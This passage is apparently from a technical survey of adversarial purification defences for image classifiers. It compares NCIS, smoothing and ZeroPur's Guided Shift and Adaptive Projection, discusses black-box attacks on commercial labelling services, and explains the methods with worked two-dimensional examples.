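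### Results against attacks that ignore the purifier

The next table compares purifiers in front of the same ResNet-152, under three purifier-blind attacks at 16/255. NRP is a trained purifier that was the strongest published competitor on ImageNet at the time. MIFGSM resembles PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next, and DIFGSM randomly transforms the image at each step.

| Purifier | Standard | PGD | MIFGSM | DIFGSM |
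|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.25% | 6.20% | 6.34% | 0.43% |
| Fewer colour levels | 76.66% | 6.22% | 6.35% | 0.46% |
| Total variation minimisation | 69.84% | 17.41% | 9.32% | 5.02% |
| NRP | 74.04% | 10.71% | 12.35% | 2.59% |
| Repeated smoothing | 63.32% | 44.92% | 24.28% | 22.28% |
| NCIS | 68.93% | 48.06% | 39.05% | 33.29% |

Reducing the colour levels, one of the feature squeezers, does not help at this budget. It leaves 16 levels per colour, spaced 17 steps apart, so a shift of 16 steps moves nearly every value to a different level.

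Under PGD, NCIS has only about three points more robust accuracy than repeated smoothing. When Cha and colleagues trained NCIS on different amounts of data, its robust accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 49.1% with no clear trend, so training runs alone can differ by nearly as much. The gain in standard accuracy, between five and six points, is more dependable. The lead in robust accuracy grows to about 15 points under MIFGSM and 11 under DIFGSM, which better justifies the extra network.

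The PGD column also makes both methods look more robust than they are. An attacker who knows nothing about the purifier can still choose DIFGSM over PGD, so the robust accuracy of NCIS against such an attacker is at most 33.3%, and could be lower if the attacker picked the best attack for each image. The PGD attack in the table is also fairly mild. It takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so a colour value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it the same way. Cha and colleagues also ran longer PGD attacks, and their two methods still kept more accuracy than the other purifiers.

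Cha and colleagues report that NCIS has up to four times the robust accuracy of FD, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with a standard accuracy of 64.0%. The comparison favours NCIS because the attacker has FD's whole defence, which is in the classifier's weights, but only the undefended classifier from NCIS. When the researchers instead computed the attack on a different classifier, FD was the most robust defence.

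Perturbations with an ℓ2 limit were easier to remove. Against an ℓ2 version of PGD, NCIS scored 64.3% and repeated smoothing 60.7%, but total variation minimisation was close behind at 59.2%.

The defences ranked differently against the gradient-free Square Attack. With 300 queries per image at 8/255, accuracy was 62.6% with fewer colour levels, 58.5% with NCIS and 55.3% with repeated smoothing. The attack's perturbations have a visible structure that does not cancel out within a small patch, which Cha and colleagues list as a limitation.

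### The test on four commercial services

Cha and colleagues also tested the purifiers on the image-labelling services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Clarifai. These services' classifiers are not public, so the researchers computed attacks at 16/255 on five public networks together and sent the attacked images to each service. They kept an image only if the attack had replaced all five of the service's top labels. For each service, they tested on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images and used another 20 pairs to choose the number of passes, which was between one and three.

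The table gives the share of purified images whose top label matched the service's top label for the untouched clean image. Without a purifier, the score is 100% on the clean images and 0% on the attacked ones because of how the pairs were selected.

| Service | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, attacked | NCIS, clean | NCIS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45% | 11% | 60% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 20% | 78% | 13% |
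| Clarifai | 72% | 55% | 76% | 55% |
| Google | 42% | 11% | 54% | 20% |

Clarifai's labels were easy to recover, and even JPEG compression restored 45% of them. On the other three services, NCIS recovered the top label for at most one attacked image in five. It also changed the top label of 40% of the clean images on Amazon's service and 46% on Google's. Purifying every image sent to Amazon would therefore recover more top labels on attacked images than it changed on clean ones only if at least about three quarters of the images were successful attacks.

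This measure is strict, since a service that returns "bird" instead of "parrot" isn't wrong. A more lenient measure is the share of the top five labels that remain. By that measure, NCIS scored between 72% and 86% on clean images. On attacked images, it scored 62% with Clarifai and between 21% and 28% with the other services.

### Can the purifier stay secret?

All these results assume an attacker who doesn't take the purifier into account. Cha and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation in practice, because a company that hosts a classifier keeps its software on its own machines. An attacker would have to break into the service to compute gradients through the purifier, and the break-in would then be a bigger worry than the classifier's robustness. They consider it more realistic that an attacker prepares images against the classifier, or a substitute for it, and that the company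 adds a purifier as an extra guard.

There is good evidence that attackers do worse when they don't know how a system preprocesses its inputs. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attacks that send images to a system and observe only the label. One such attack needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 3.7 against an ImageNet classifier without preprocessing, and up to 28.5 when a single common step, such as resizing or compression, was added. Such a step makes many slightly different images identical, so the attacker learns nothing from many of its queries. A blur should have a similar effect on random probes, since it removes most of their fine detail.

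*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found the same for Magika, a classifier that works on files rather than images. When the defender secretly changed which bytes of a file the model reads, attacks prepared on the public version succeeded much less often. But nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker made larger changes than the model was trained on.

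Anyone who can send images to a service and read the labels is already testing the purifier and the classifier together, which weakens Cha and colleagues' claim that an adaptive attack requires a break-in. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier mislabels and shrinks the alteration while the label stays wrong. The attack needs neither gradients nor a substitute network, and it worked on two of Clarifai's models.

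An attacker can also find out what the preprocessing is. Sitawarin and colleagues identified common preprocessors with a few hundred queries, which an attacker needs to make only once to attack many images. Their attacks then worked as well as they would have against the classifier alone. Cropping is the simplest example. One attack needed a distortion of 3.6 with no preprocessor, 4.2 when it did not account for cropping, and 3.6 again once it ignored the discarded border. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* likewise attacked image resizing, the defences built around it and the classifier as one system, using only the final labels. It found most of those defences ineffective.

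These results apply more directly to plain smoothing than to NCIS. An attacker can guess a Gaussian filter by trying a few widths and numbers of passes. The simplest attack of Sitawarin and colleagues assumes that applying the preprocessor twice has the same effect as applying it once, which isn't true of a blur. They have another attack for such preprocessors, which favours changes that survive the preprocessing. For a blur, those are low-frequency changes. NCIS contains a trained network, which is much harder to guess. But an attacker who suspected that NCIS was in use could train a similar network, since the method is public and Cha and colleagues used only 5% of the ImageNet training images.

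*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes that a service detect this kind of probing by keeping a history of queries and looking for the sequences that such attacks produce. It also presents a way to disguise the queries, so monitoring them makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them all.

The strongest case for secrecy comes from Cha and colleagues' experiment on commercial services, though they make little of it. The user purifies the image before sending it, without the company's involvement. An attacker can query the company's service as often as they like, but the answers come from the classifier alone. The purifier-blind figures are therefore a fair guide as long as the attacker never learns the results for the user's purified images. If a company puts the purifier behind a public interface, those figures become a poor guide, because every answer gives the attacker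 some information about the whole defence.

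## Coarse correction: moving the image towards its blurred copy

Cha and colleagues trained NCIS to reproduce an image pixel by pixel. But two images with almost identical pixels can have embeddings that are far apart, and the label depends on the embedding. ZeroPur's coarse step, Guided Shift, therefore changes an image to bring its embedding closer to that of its blurred copy. Guided Shift is based partly on three earlier defences that also used a network's internal features as a guide, all of which required training.

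### Matching features instead of pixels

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, began with two ordinary denoisers for ImageNet, trained to match clean images pixel by pixel. They tested both on purifier-blind attacks at 16/255. Compared with using no denoiser, one cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The other cut the error only to 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

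To explain this, they measured how far the features at each layer of the classifier had moved from those of the clean image:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the list of features at layer l for the clean image x, and x′ is the altered image. The results are averages over 30 attacked images. After pixel denoising, the remaining perturbation was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was almost as large as for attacked images that had not been denoised, and much larger than for images with random noise.

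Their solution, HGD, is the denoiser that Dabouei and colleagues later attacked with smooth perturbations. It is trained to reduce the difference between the classifier's top-layer features for the denoised image and for the clean one. Only the denoiser needs training, and Liao and colleagues used 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 clean ones. The version that compares logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, raised accuracy on the same attacks to 69.2%. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so the denoiser was partly adding a helpful perturbation. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) soon presented adversarial examples that defeat HGD at 4/255.

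HGD needs clean images to compare with, and these are available only during training. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) presents SOAP, which needs only the suspect image because it uses the network's error on a side task that requires no label. As side tasks, Shi and colleagues tried agreement between two altered versions of an image, reconstructing the image, and recognising how far it had been rotated. An attack on the label tends to disturb these tasks too, because they use the same embedding. SOAP then runs PGD in reverse, changing the image in small steps to lower the side-task error. Training the classifier on a side task reduced its standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, before any purification, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 90.5%, while the networks trained for SOAP scored 86.4% with the agreement task and 73.6% with rotation.

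Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, left the classifier unchanged and trained only a two-layer network on its embeddings of clean images. They used a contrastive loss, which is low when cropped and recoloured versions of one image have similar features and versions of different images do not. The method therefore needs a set of other images at test time. Attacks raise this loss even though they don't target it, and the purifier lowers it again. Croce and colleagues later found that adding this purifier slightly lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier.

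Mao and colleagues first included Gaussian blur among the alterations, then removed it because it favoured overly smooth perturbations. ZeroPur relies on blur alone, so the same problem could affect it.

Guided Shift most resembles SOAP's agreement task, which compares the image with a flipped and cropped copy. Flipping an image does not remove the perturbation, so neither version is a better guide to the clean image. A blurred copy should contain less of the perturbation than the original image. If it does, the purifier can use it as a reference without any training.

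### The manifold hypothesis

Bi and colleagues, who developed ZeroPur, justify the method with the manifold hypothesis. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where nearly every point looks like television static. The hypothesis is that photographs lie on or near a much thinner, curved surface in that space, called a manifold. If so, an adversarial example is a point that the attacker has pushed off the manifold, and purification moves it back.

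Nobody has a formula for this surface, so Bi and colleagues use the classifier's embedding space as an approximation. The approximation is loose, since every array of pixels, even static, has an embedding. The relevant region of the embedding space is where natural images of the right class fall. An attacked photograph of a dog may have an embedding that is normal for a cat, which puts it on the wrong part of the surface rather than off it. Shi and colleagues similarly describe attacks as shifting the embedding towards a false class.

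The geometric picture motivates Guided Shift, but the method only needs the blurred copy to lie in a useful direction from the attacked image.

### What the theorem shows

Bi and colleagues' theorem describes how a perturbation travels through the network. It uses a Taylor expansion, which expresses the change in a function through its slope and its curvature. For the first layer,

f₁(x + δ) = f₁(x) + e₁, where e₁ = ∇f₁(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ∇²f₁(x̄)δ

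The first term of e₁ is the slope at x times the perturbation. The second contains the curvature ∇²f₁, taken at a point x̄ somewhere between x and x + δ that makes the equation exact. The next layer receives f₁(x) + e₁ instead of f₁(x), so the same expansion applies with e₁ in the place of δ. For layer l,

e_l = ∇f_l(u)ᵀe_{l−1} + ½ e_{l−1}ᵀ∇²f_l(ū)e_{l−1}

where u is what layer l receives for the clean image, and ū lies between that and what it receives for the attacked image. The deviation after the last layer is e(δ), the displacement of the embedding.

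In a hypothetical network where each layer squares a single number, an input of 1 stays at 1. If an attacker changes the input to 1.1, the first layer gives 1.21, and the deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.21. Of this, 0.20 comes from the slope of the squaring function and 0.01 from its curvature. The second layer gives about 1.46, a deviation of 0.46. The theorem also covers a network where each layer halves its input, which would shrink the deviation from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.025.

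So the theorem shows that a perturbation propagates, but not that it grows. The evidence for growth comes from experiments such as Liao and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements. The theorem also assumes that every layer is twice differentiable. The usual ResNet doesn't meet this condition because its layers set negative values to zero, which creates a kink at zero. A deviation still passes from layer to layer in such a network, but the formula does not hold exactly.

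More importantly for Guided Shift, the derivation does not involve blurring at all. It holds for any change to the image, including random noise. Whether the blurred copy points towards the right class is a separate question, which some simple algebra makes clearer. The step from the attacked image's embedding to that of its blurred copy is

f(blur(x + δ)) − f(x + δ) = −e(δ) + b + r

with

b = f(blur(x)) − f(x)

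r = f(blur(x + δ)) − f(blur(x))

This is exact for any filter, because the added terms cancel. The term −e(δ) is the correction that a perfect purifier would make. The error b is the shift that blurring causes in the embedding of the clean image, and r is the effect the perturbation still has after blurring. The direction is good when b and r are small compared with e(δ), or when they cancel each other. A stronger blur usually makes r smaller and b larger.

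Bi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in words. Too much blur makes the image unrecognisable to the classifier, while a little blur does not move it far enough to undo the attack. They considered several simple alterations, including colour changes, greyscale conversion and Gaussian blur, and found that blurring improved accuracy on attacked images. It also restored some of the classifier's activity in parts of the image where the attack had disrupted it. The case for using blur as a guide depends on these observations, which were made on particular classifiers and attacks.

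### Guided Shift, step by step

Guided Shift moves the image a little way towards its blurred copy, blurs the result, and moves it again. The whole procedure is:

1. Add a small amount of random noise to the received image.
2. Blur the current image, with either a 3 by 3 median filter or a Gaussian filter.
3. Compute the embeddings of the current image and of the blurred copy.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and its gradient with respect to the image.
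5. Move every colour value by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the similarity.
6. Pull back any value that has moved further from the received image than the purification radius allows, or has left the valid range from 0 to 1.
7. Go back to step 2 with the new image, for ten rounds in total.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

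It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. One round of Guided Shift is then

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + η · sign(∇s(f(xₜ), f(blur(xₜ))))]

where η is the step size and Π is the pull-back in step 6. This has the same form as PGD, with the similarity in place of the classification loss. No label appears in it, so the purifier can run it on an image whose class it does not know.

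The published algorithm contains two slips in notation that would matter to anyone who implemented it literally. Bi and colleagues call d a distance and write of reducing it, but they define it as the cosine similarity. Their update adds the gradient, which increases d. This is correct for a similarity, but it would push the image away from its blurred copy if d were a distance.

The other error is in the pull-back. As printed, the algorithm limits the image's own values to between −ε and ε, where ε is the purification radius. The paper's usual radius is 1.25 times the attacker's budget, or 10/255 against an attack at 8/255. Every colour value would then be between 0 and about 0.04, making the image almost black. The limit has to apply to the change from the received image, as Shi and colleagues write it for SOAP.

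The algorithm also does not specify whether the blurred copy is held fixed when the gradient is computed. The copy is made from the image, so changing the image changes both embeddings. If the gradient accounts for this, the similarity can rise because the image becomes more like its copy, which is the intended purification, or because the copy becomes more like the attacked image. Holding the copy fixed within each round, and making a new one for the next, prevents the gradient from pulling the copy towards the attacked image.

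Guided Shift uses the blurred image only to find a direction in which to move the input, whereas the repeated smoothing of Cha and colleagues outputs the blurred image itself, with its detail gone. With a radius of 10/255, Guided Shift can change each colour value by at most 10 of its 255 steps. A single pass of the small kernel in the earlier example changed the pixels beside a sharp edge by 25 steps. The purified image therefore still looks sharp to a person, even when its embedding has moved a long way.

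Bi and colleagues chose many small steps for ZeroPur so that the correction could build up without a heavy blur. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps worked better for SOAP. Small steps could leave the purifier stuck near the attacked image, where no small change lowered the side-task error. But SOAP's classifiers had been trained on noisy images and could tolerate the roughness from large steps. ZeroPur uses whatever classifier it is given, so large steps are riskier.

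### How close the image gets

To see whether the image was moving the right way, Bi and colleagues compared it with the clean original after each round on CIFAR-10. A real purifier could not do this because it has no access to the original. They measured the cosine similarity between the clean image's embedding and the embeddings of the current image and its blurred copy. They tested the 3 by 3 median filter and a Gaussian filter with a σ of 1.2.

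In every round, with both filters, the blurred copy was closer to the clean image than the current image was. Both became more similar to the clean image as the rounds went on. This is the most direct evidence, at least for these attacks and classifiers, that the blur provides a useful direction, which the theorem does not show.

The two curves also converged and levelled off. Bi and colleagues take this to mean that the blurred copies can move the image towards the manifold but not all the way back. They reasonably attribute this to the poor quality of the copies, whose embeddings the classifier often cannot recognise. They also conclude that Guided Shift approximates a convex function, one with no false minima, but this does not follow, because many searches on irregular functions also improve quickly and then stall.

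A simpler reason for the plateau is that the image already agrees with its blurred copy. Guided Shift increases the similarity between their embeddings, which cannot rise further once the two point the same way. This agreement does not guarantee the right class. For example, a plain grey square is identical to its blurred copy but contains no object. The purification radius may also stop some images earlier, when many of their colour values have reached the limit.

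Bi and colleagues' ImageNet examples suggest that the starting direction matters a great deal. The remaining difference from the clean image looked like scattered noise when Guided Shift succeeded, but still had a recognisable structure when it failed. In some failures, Guided Shift changed the label to another wrong one.

### A worked example in two dimensions

An image can move in the right direction and still keep the wrong label, as this invented example shows in two dimensions (real embeddings have hundreds). Suppose the clean image of a dog has the embedding (1, 0), and an attack moves it to (0, 1). The classifier's boundary runs at 45 degrees, with dogs below it and cats above. The blurred copy of the attacked image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to the clean embedding but still on the cat side of the boundary.

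All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is just their dot product.

| Image | Embedding | Angle | Similarity to the clean image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | Dog |
| Attacked | (0, 1) | 90° | 0 | Cat |
| Blurred copy of the attacked image | (0.6, 0.8) | 53° | 0.6 | Cat |
| Any image on the boundary | (0.707, 0.707) | 45° | 0.707 | Undecided |

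For simplicity, this example keeps the reference fixed at (0.6, 0.8) instead of making a new blurred copy in each round. The attacked image starts with a similarity of 0.8 to the reference. Guided Shift raises this to 1, which moves the image's embedding to (0.6, 0.8) and increases its similarity to the clean image from 0 to 0.6. A dog label requires a similarity above 0.707, so the embedding would have to rotate more than 45 degrees, but it has rotated only 37.

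The direction of the step to the reference was fairly good. A perfect correction would be (1, −1), the vector from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The step is (0.6, −0.2), which is about 27 degrees off. Subtracting the perfect correction from the step gives (−0.4, 0.8), the combined error b + r from the earlier formula. Guided Shift fails here because it stops at the reference, which is on the wrong side of the boundary.

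If the reference stays fixed, an image that reaches its blurred copy's embedding gets the same label as the copy, so the outcome is no better than classifying the copy directly. In the real method the reference can move, because each round blurs an image that already contains less of the attack's effect. The new copy may then be closer to the clean image than the old one was, and the image can move towards it. The measured plateau suggests that this extra movement soon stops.

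### Why clean images suffer

When the purifier receives a clean image, δ is zero, so e(δ) and r are also zero. The step then consists only of b, the damage that the blur does to the embedding, and Guided Shift moves the image in the direction of that damage.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that blurring removes the whole perturbation, so the clean and attacked images have the same blurred copy, at (0.6, 0.8). This copy was too weak a reference to correct the attacked image. Guided Shift also moves the clean image towards it, from 0 to 53 degrees, which crosses the boundary and changes the label from dog, which is correct, to cat.

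Keeping the pixel changes small does not prevent this. Attacks can move an embedding far with small, coordinated changes, and Guided Shift makes the same kind of changes with the same sort of gradient step. Using the sign of the gradient makes the problem worse because it discards the gradient's size, so an image that already agrees closely with its blurred copy gets steps as large as one that disagrees strongly. Each new blur also starts from an image that has already drifted, so the errors can add up over the ten rounds.

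Bi and colleagues warn that repeated guidance by blurred copies can move natural images off the manifold. In their CIFAR-10 tests, only about half of the clean images were classified correctly after Guided Shift alone. The effect on an image's classification depends on the classifier as well as the filter. A classifier trained with heavily altered images tends to be less affected by blur, which makes b smaller and the reference more reliable for both clean and attacked images.

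## Fine correction: continuing past the blurred reference

If an image's embedding stops at its blurred copy's embedding, the classifier gives the image the copy's label, which is often wrong. ZeroPur therefore uses the copy only to find a direction. Its coarse step, Guided Shift, moves the image's embedding toward the copy's. Its fine step, Adaptive Projection, starts again from the received image and moves its embedding in the same direction, but continues past the copy's.

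### Adaptive Projection, step by step

The fine step needs two images: the one the purifier received, x₀, and the result of Guided Shift, x_g. From these it makes the purified image, x_p:

1. Choose several layers of the classifier. At each one, subtract the features of x₀ from those of x_g. The difference, Δg, is the direction in which the coarse step moved the features, and it stays fixed from here on.
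2. Set x_p equal to x₀, which discards the coarse step's changes to the pixels.
3. At each chosen layer, subtract the features of x₀ from those of x_p to get Δp.
4. Take the dot product of Δp and Δg at each layer, and average over the layers.
5. Subtract a penalty that grows as x_p moves away from x₀.
6. Move x_p a small step in the direction that raises the total, then pull back any colour value that has left the purification radius or the valid range.
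7. Go back to step 3, for 50 steps in total.

As a formula, the fine step tries to

maximise over x_p: λ₁ · average(Δp · Δg) − λ₂ · ‖φ(x_p) − φ(x₀)‖

where φ is a list of the classifier's activations and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. With a radius of 10/255, each step is 0.2/255. Fifty such steps add up to exactly 10/255, so a colour value reaches the limit only if every step pushes it the same way.

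The dot product is the distance the features have moved along Δg, multiplied by the length of Δg. Unlike the cosine similarity in Guided Shift, it has no upper bound and keeps rising as the features move further along Δg, so the penalty, the radius or the number of steps has to limit the movement.

It also neither rewards nor penalizes feature movement at right angles to Δg, even if that movement carries the features into another class. Using several layers probably limits this, since a change to the image then has to work for all of them at once.

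Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the dot product. One version of the formula in ZeroPur (Liu et al.) puts a minus sign in front of the dot product but still maximises the result, which would move the image in the wrong direction. The paper's text makes clear that the projection should increase.

### The two-dimensional example, continued

In the invented example, the clean dog image has the embedding (1, 0) and the attacked image has (0, 1). Guided Shift stops at the blurred copy's embedding, (0.6, 0.8), which is still on the cat side. The coarse change is therefore (0.6, −0.2), and its dot product with itself is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

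Going twice as far adds (1.2, −0.4) to the attacked embedding and gives (1.2, 0.6). The dot product doubles to 0.80. The similarity to the clean embedding rises from 0.6 to about 0.894, which is above the boundary of 0.707, so the label is now dog.

| Distance, in coarse steps | Embedding | Dot product | Similarity to the clean image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.6 | Cat |
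| 1.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.50 | 0.707 | Undecided |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.894 | Dog |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 2.00 | 1 | Dog |

The image crosses the boundary at 1.25 times the distance to the blurred copy. At twice that distance, its embedding is 0.63 from the clean one, the closest it gets along this line. At five times the distance, its embedding points in the same direction as the clean one but is three times as long. A real network might never produce such an embedding, and the purification radius would probably stop the image long before that point.

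The earlier formula for the coarse direction, −e(δ) + b + r, explains why going further can help. Here e(δ) is the attack's displacement of the embedding, b is the damage that blurring does to the clean image, and r is what remains of the attack after blurring. An image that goes t times as far along this direction ends up at

f(x) + (1 − t) · e(δ) + t · (b + r)

Suppose the blur leaves half of the attack's displacement, so that r = ½e(δ). At t = 1, half of the attack remains. At t = 2, the attack cancels completely, but the blur damage doubles to 2b. Continuing past the reference therefore corrects for a blur that was too weak, but it also increases any damage from the blur. In the example, a half-strength r gives b = (0.1, 0.3), and 2b = (0.2, 0.6) is the difference between (1.2, 0.6) and the clean embedding.

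The best distance depends on quantities that the purifier cannot observe. *TARO*, a purifier that uses a diffusion model, shows how much the choice can matter. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, make two denoised versions of the image: a coarse one, u_c, after adding heavy noise, and a finer one, u_f, after adding light noise. They then move the image towards

u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

When γ = 1, the target is the finer version, and when γ is larger, the target lies beyond that version on the line from the smoother one. ZeroPur also continues past the second point on a line, but its line starts from the attacked image. Wesego and Rooshenas show that the target's expected squared error is the sum of two terms, one from the systematic errors of the two versions and one from their random errors. Both terms are quadratic in γ, so past some value, increasing γ must increase the error unless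 the two versions have identical errors.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Against an adaptive PGD attack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 85.9% at γ = 1, 87.0% at 1.5, 79.7% at 2 and 55.8% at 3. The gain from raising γ from 1 to 1.5 is within the variation between runs, but raising it to 3 lowers accuracy by about 30 points. Against an attack with an ℓ2 limit, the best value was 2, so the best γ depends on the attack, which the defender may not know. The attack approximates the gradient through the purifier, so the true accuracies may be lower.

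### The penalty that protects clean images

For a clean image, the coarse direction reflects only the damage from blurring, so moving further along it adds more damage. If the clean dog image has the same blurred copy as the attacked image, its coarse change is (−0.4, 0.8). Going twice as far takes it to (0.2, 1.6), and its similarity to the original embedding falls to 0.12. Liu and colleagues observe in practice that, without a counterweight, the fine step moves clean images further from their original embeddings than the coarse step does.

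The penalty in step 5, called perceptual regularisation, is the counterweight. It is a version of LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The usual version compares the activations of a trained network and adjusts the comparison to match human judgements. ZeroPur uses the activations of the classifier it protects and omits this adjustment. At each layer, it rescales the activations across channels, divides them by the square root of the product of the layer's width and height, and appends them to the list φ(x). The penalty is the length of the difference between the two images' lists, treated as vectors.

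This penalty measures how much the classifier's features for the image have changed. It is useful for a clean image because the original features were correct. For an attacked image, it keeps the features of x_p close to those the attacker chose, which hinders the correction.

The penalty must therefore be weaker than the projection on attacked images and stronger on clean ones. Liu and colleagues write F₁ for the pull of the projection and F₂ for the pull of the penalty, both gradients with respect to the image, and require

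F₁ > F₂ if x₀ is adversarial, and F₁ < F₂ if x₀ is natural

They introduce this as an assumption. The method works if a force with these properties exists, and they propose LPIPS as that force without deriving the inequalities from its formula. F₁ and F₂ are lists of numbers, one for each colour value, so "greater than" in the inequalities presumably compares their overall sizes. They choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by grid search, trying combinations and keeping one that performs well.

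A simplified case shows what the assumption demands. Suppose that both terms measure the features in the same way, and that the image moves straight along the coarse change w. After t coarse steps, the projection has gained λ₁t‖w‖² and the penalty has cost λ₂t‖w‖. The gain is larger only if

‖w‖ > λ₂/λ₁

The penalty then acts as a threshold on the length of the coarse step. Images that Guided Shift moved farther than this threshold continue, and the rest stay where they were. The method separates attacked from clean images only if the coarse step is longer on the attacked ones.

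In the example, the attacked image's coarse change has a length of 0.63. If the blur leaves half of the attack, the clean image's coarse change is (0.1, 0.3), with a length of 0.32, and any ratio between the two lengths works. But if the blur removes the whole attack, the clean image's coarse change is (−0.4, 0.8), with a length of 0.89, so any ratio that holds the clean image in place also holds the attacked one. The attacked image and its blurred copy are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

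Real classifiers do better than the second case. Liu and colleagues ran the fine step on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty, using a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet. On both, the penalty greatly raised standard accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Restarting from x₀ must help here, because the fine step then starts without the coarse step's pixel changes, and a strong enough penalty can leave a clean image almost untouched. With the full method, the ResNet-18 labelled 92.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.1% with no defence.

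The balance is less secure elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the full method lowered the same network's standard accuracy from 71.6% to 52.5%, so it evidently altered many clean images that it should have left alone. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 92.6% in their main test but only 80.1% in a test against attacks with an ℓ2 limit. Standard accuracy is measured without an attack, so the purifier's settings must have differed between the two tests. A defender who has to choose one setting in advance cannot count on matching the reported results of both.

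A gate is an alternative to balancing two forces. Nie and colleagues, whose defence for CLIP also relies on a low-pass filter, compare an image's features before and after filtering. They correct only the images whose features change too much and leave the rest unaltered. The gate relies on the same difference between clean and attacked images as the penalty, but applies it in a single, explicit decision. They report an average gain of 18.1% over earlier defences against the stronger of their two attacks, while maintaining accuracy on clean images.

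An attacker can target such a decision directly. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026) examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that basic adaptive attacks defeat them. All six decide whether to change the classifier's answer using a measurement that should differ between clean and attacked images. The paper's own attack creates adversarial examples that lack this difference. ZeroPur's inequalities rely on the same kind of difference, although the method was not designed for CLIP.

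### When the first direction is wrong

Adaptive Projection has no independent way to check whether the direction it receives is correct. If the blurred copy in the example had landed at (−0.6, 0.8), on the far side of the attacked image, the coarse change would be (−0.6, −0.2), and going twice as far would give (−1.2, 0.6). The dot product, which the fine step maximises, would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, exactly as in the successful case, but the similarity to the clean dog would fall from −0.6 to −0.894.

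The direction does not have to be very accurate. With two classes and a straight boundary, an image moving in any direction less than 90 degrees off the shortest route eventually crosses into the right class. With ten classes, or ImageNet's thousand, an image moving off the shortest route may enter a third class first. The radius also limits how far the image can move, so if the direction is poor, it may reach that limit before the label changes.

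Liu and colleagues trace failures on ImageNet to this cause. When Guided Shift moved an image in a wrong direction, the fine step continued in that direction and the image kept a wrong label. The classifier's training affects how often this happens. With a Gaussian blur with a σ of 1.2, the full method reached a robust accuracy of only 26.2% on a ResNet-18 trained without altered images, compared with 83.8% on one trained on blurred, recoloured and cropped images. The second classifier handles blur better, and the fine step did not correct the wrong directions taken with the first.

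They also present pictures of the differences between images as evidence that the fine step approximates the perturbation precisely. The difference between the purified and clean images closely resembles the difference between the attacked and clean images. If the pictures are labeled correctly, this suggests that the fine step did not remove the perturbation, because removing it would leave little difference between the purified and clean images. The purified image's pixels may be about as far from the clean image as the attacked image's were, even though its embedding moved back to the right class.

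### Directions from the classifier's confidence

A blurred copy is not the only source of a direction. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, start from the classifier's uncertainty. They measure it by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. On clean images, low entropy usually means a correct label. Ma and colleagues found that attacked images often have low entropy and a wrong label, and that attacks which raise the classification loss more tend to produce lower entropy. They call this the low-entropy prior.

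The REAL method first changes the image to raise the entropy, which pulls it back towards a boundary, and then changes it to lower the entropy. Lowering the entropy without raising it first would only make the classifier more confident in the attacker's label. But raising it first does not determine which side of the boundary the image ends up on, because the entropy is equally low deep inside the right class and deep inside a wrong one.

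REAL therefore needs another guide, and takes it from a side task such as SOAP's agreement task. With L for the error on the side task, the two stages are:

- Stage 1: minimise L − β₁H
- Stage 2: minimise L + β₂H

The weights depend on V, the entropy divided by its largest possible value. In stage 1, β₁ = α(1 − V)², so a confident prediction gets a strong push towards uncertainty. In stage 2, β₂ = αV², so an uncertain prediction gets a strong push towards confidence. Ma and colleagues set α to 0.25. If the classifier gives 99% to one of ten classes and splits the rest equally, V is about 0.03 and β₁ is 0.23, close to its maximum. At an even split between two classes, V is 0.30 and β₂ is only 0.02, so the side task largely determines which way the image leaves the boundary.

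Each stage takes three steps, and the method repeats the pair of stages up to five times. It stops early if both the side-task error and the entropy fall below thresholds taken from clean images. It also stops if the side-task error is low and the label has changed. The second rule counts a changed label as success, which is reasonable for an attacked image but wrong for a clean one that the classifier had labelled correctly.

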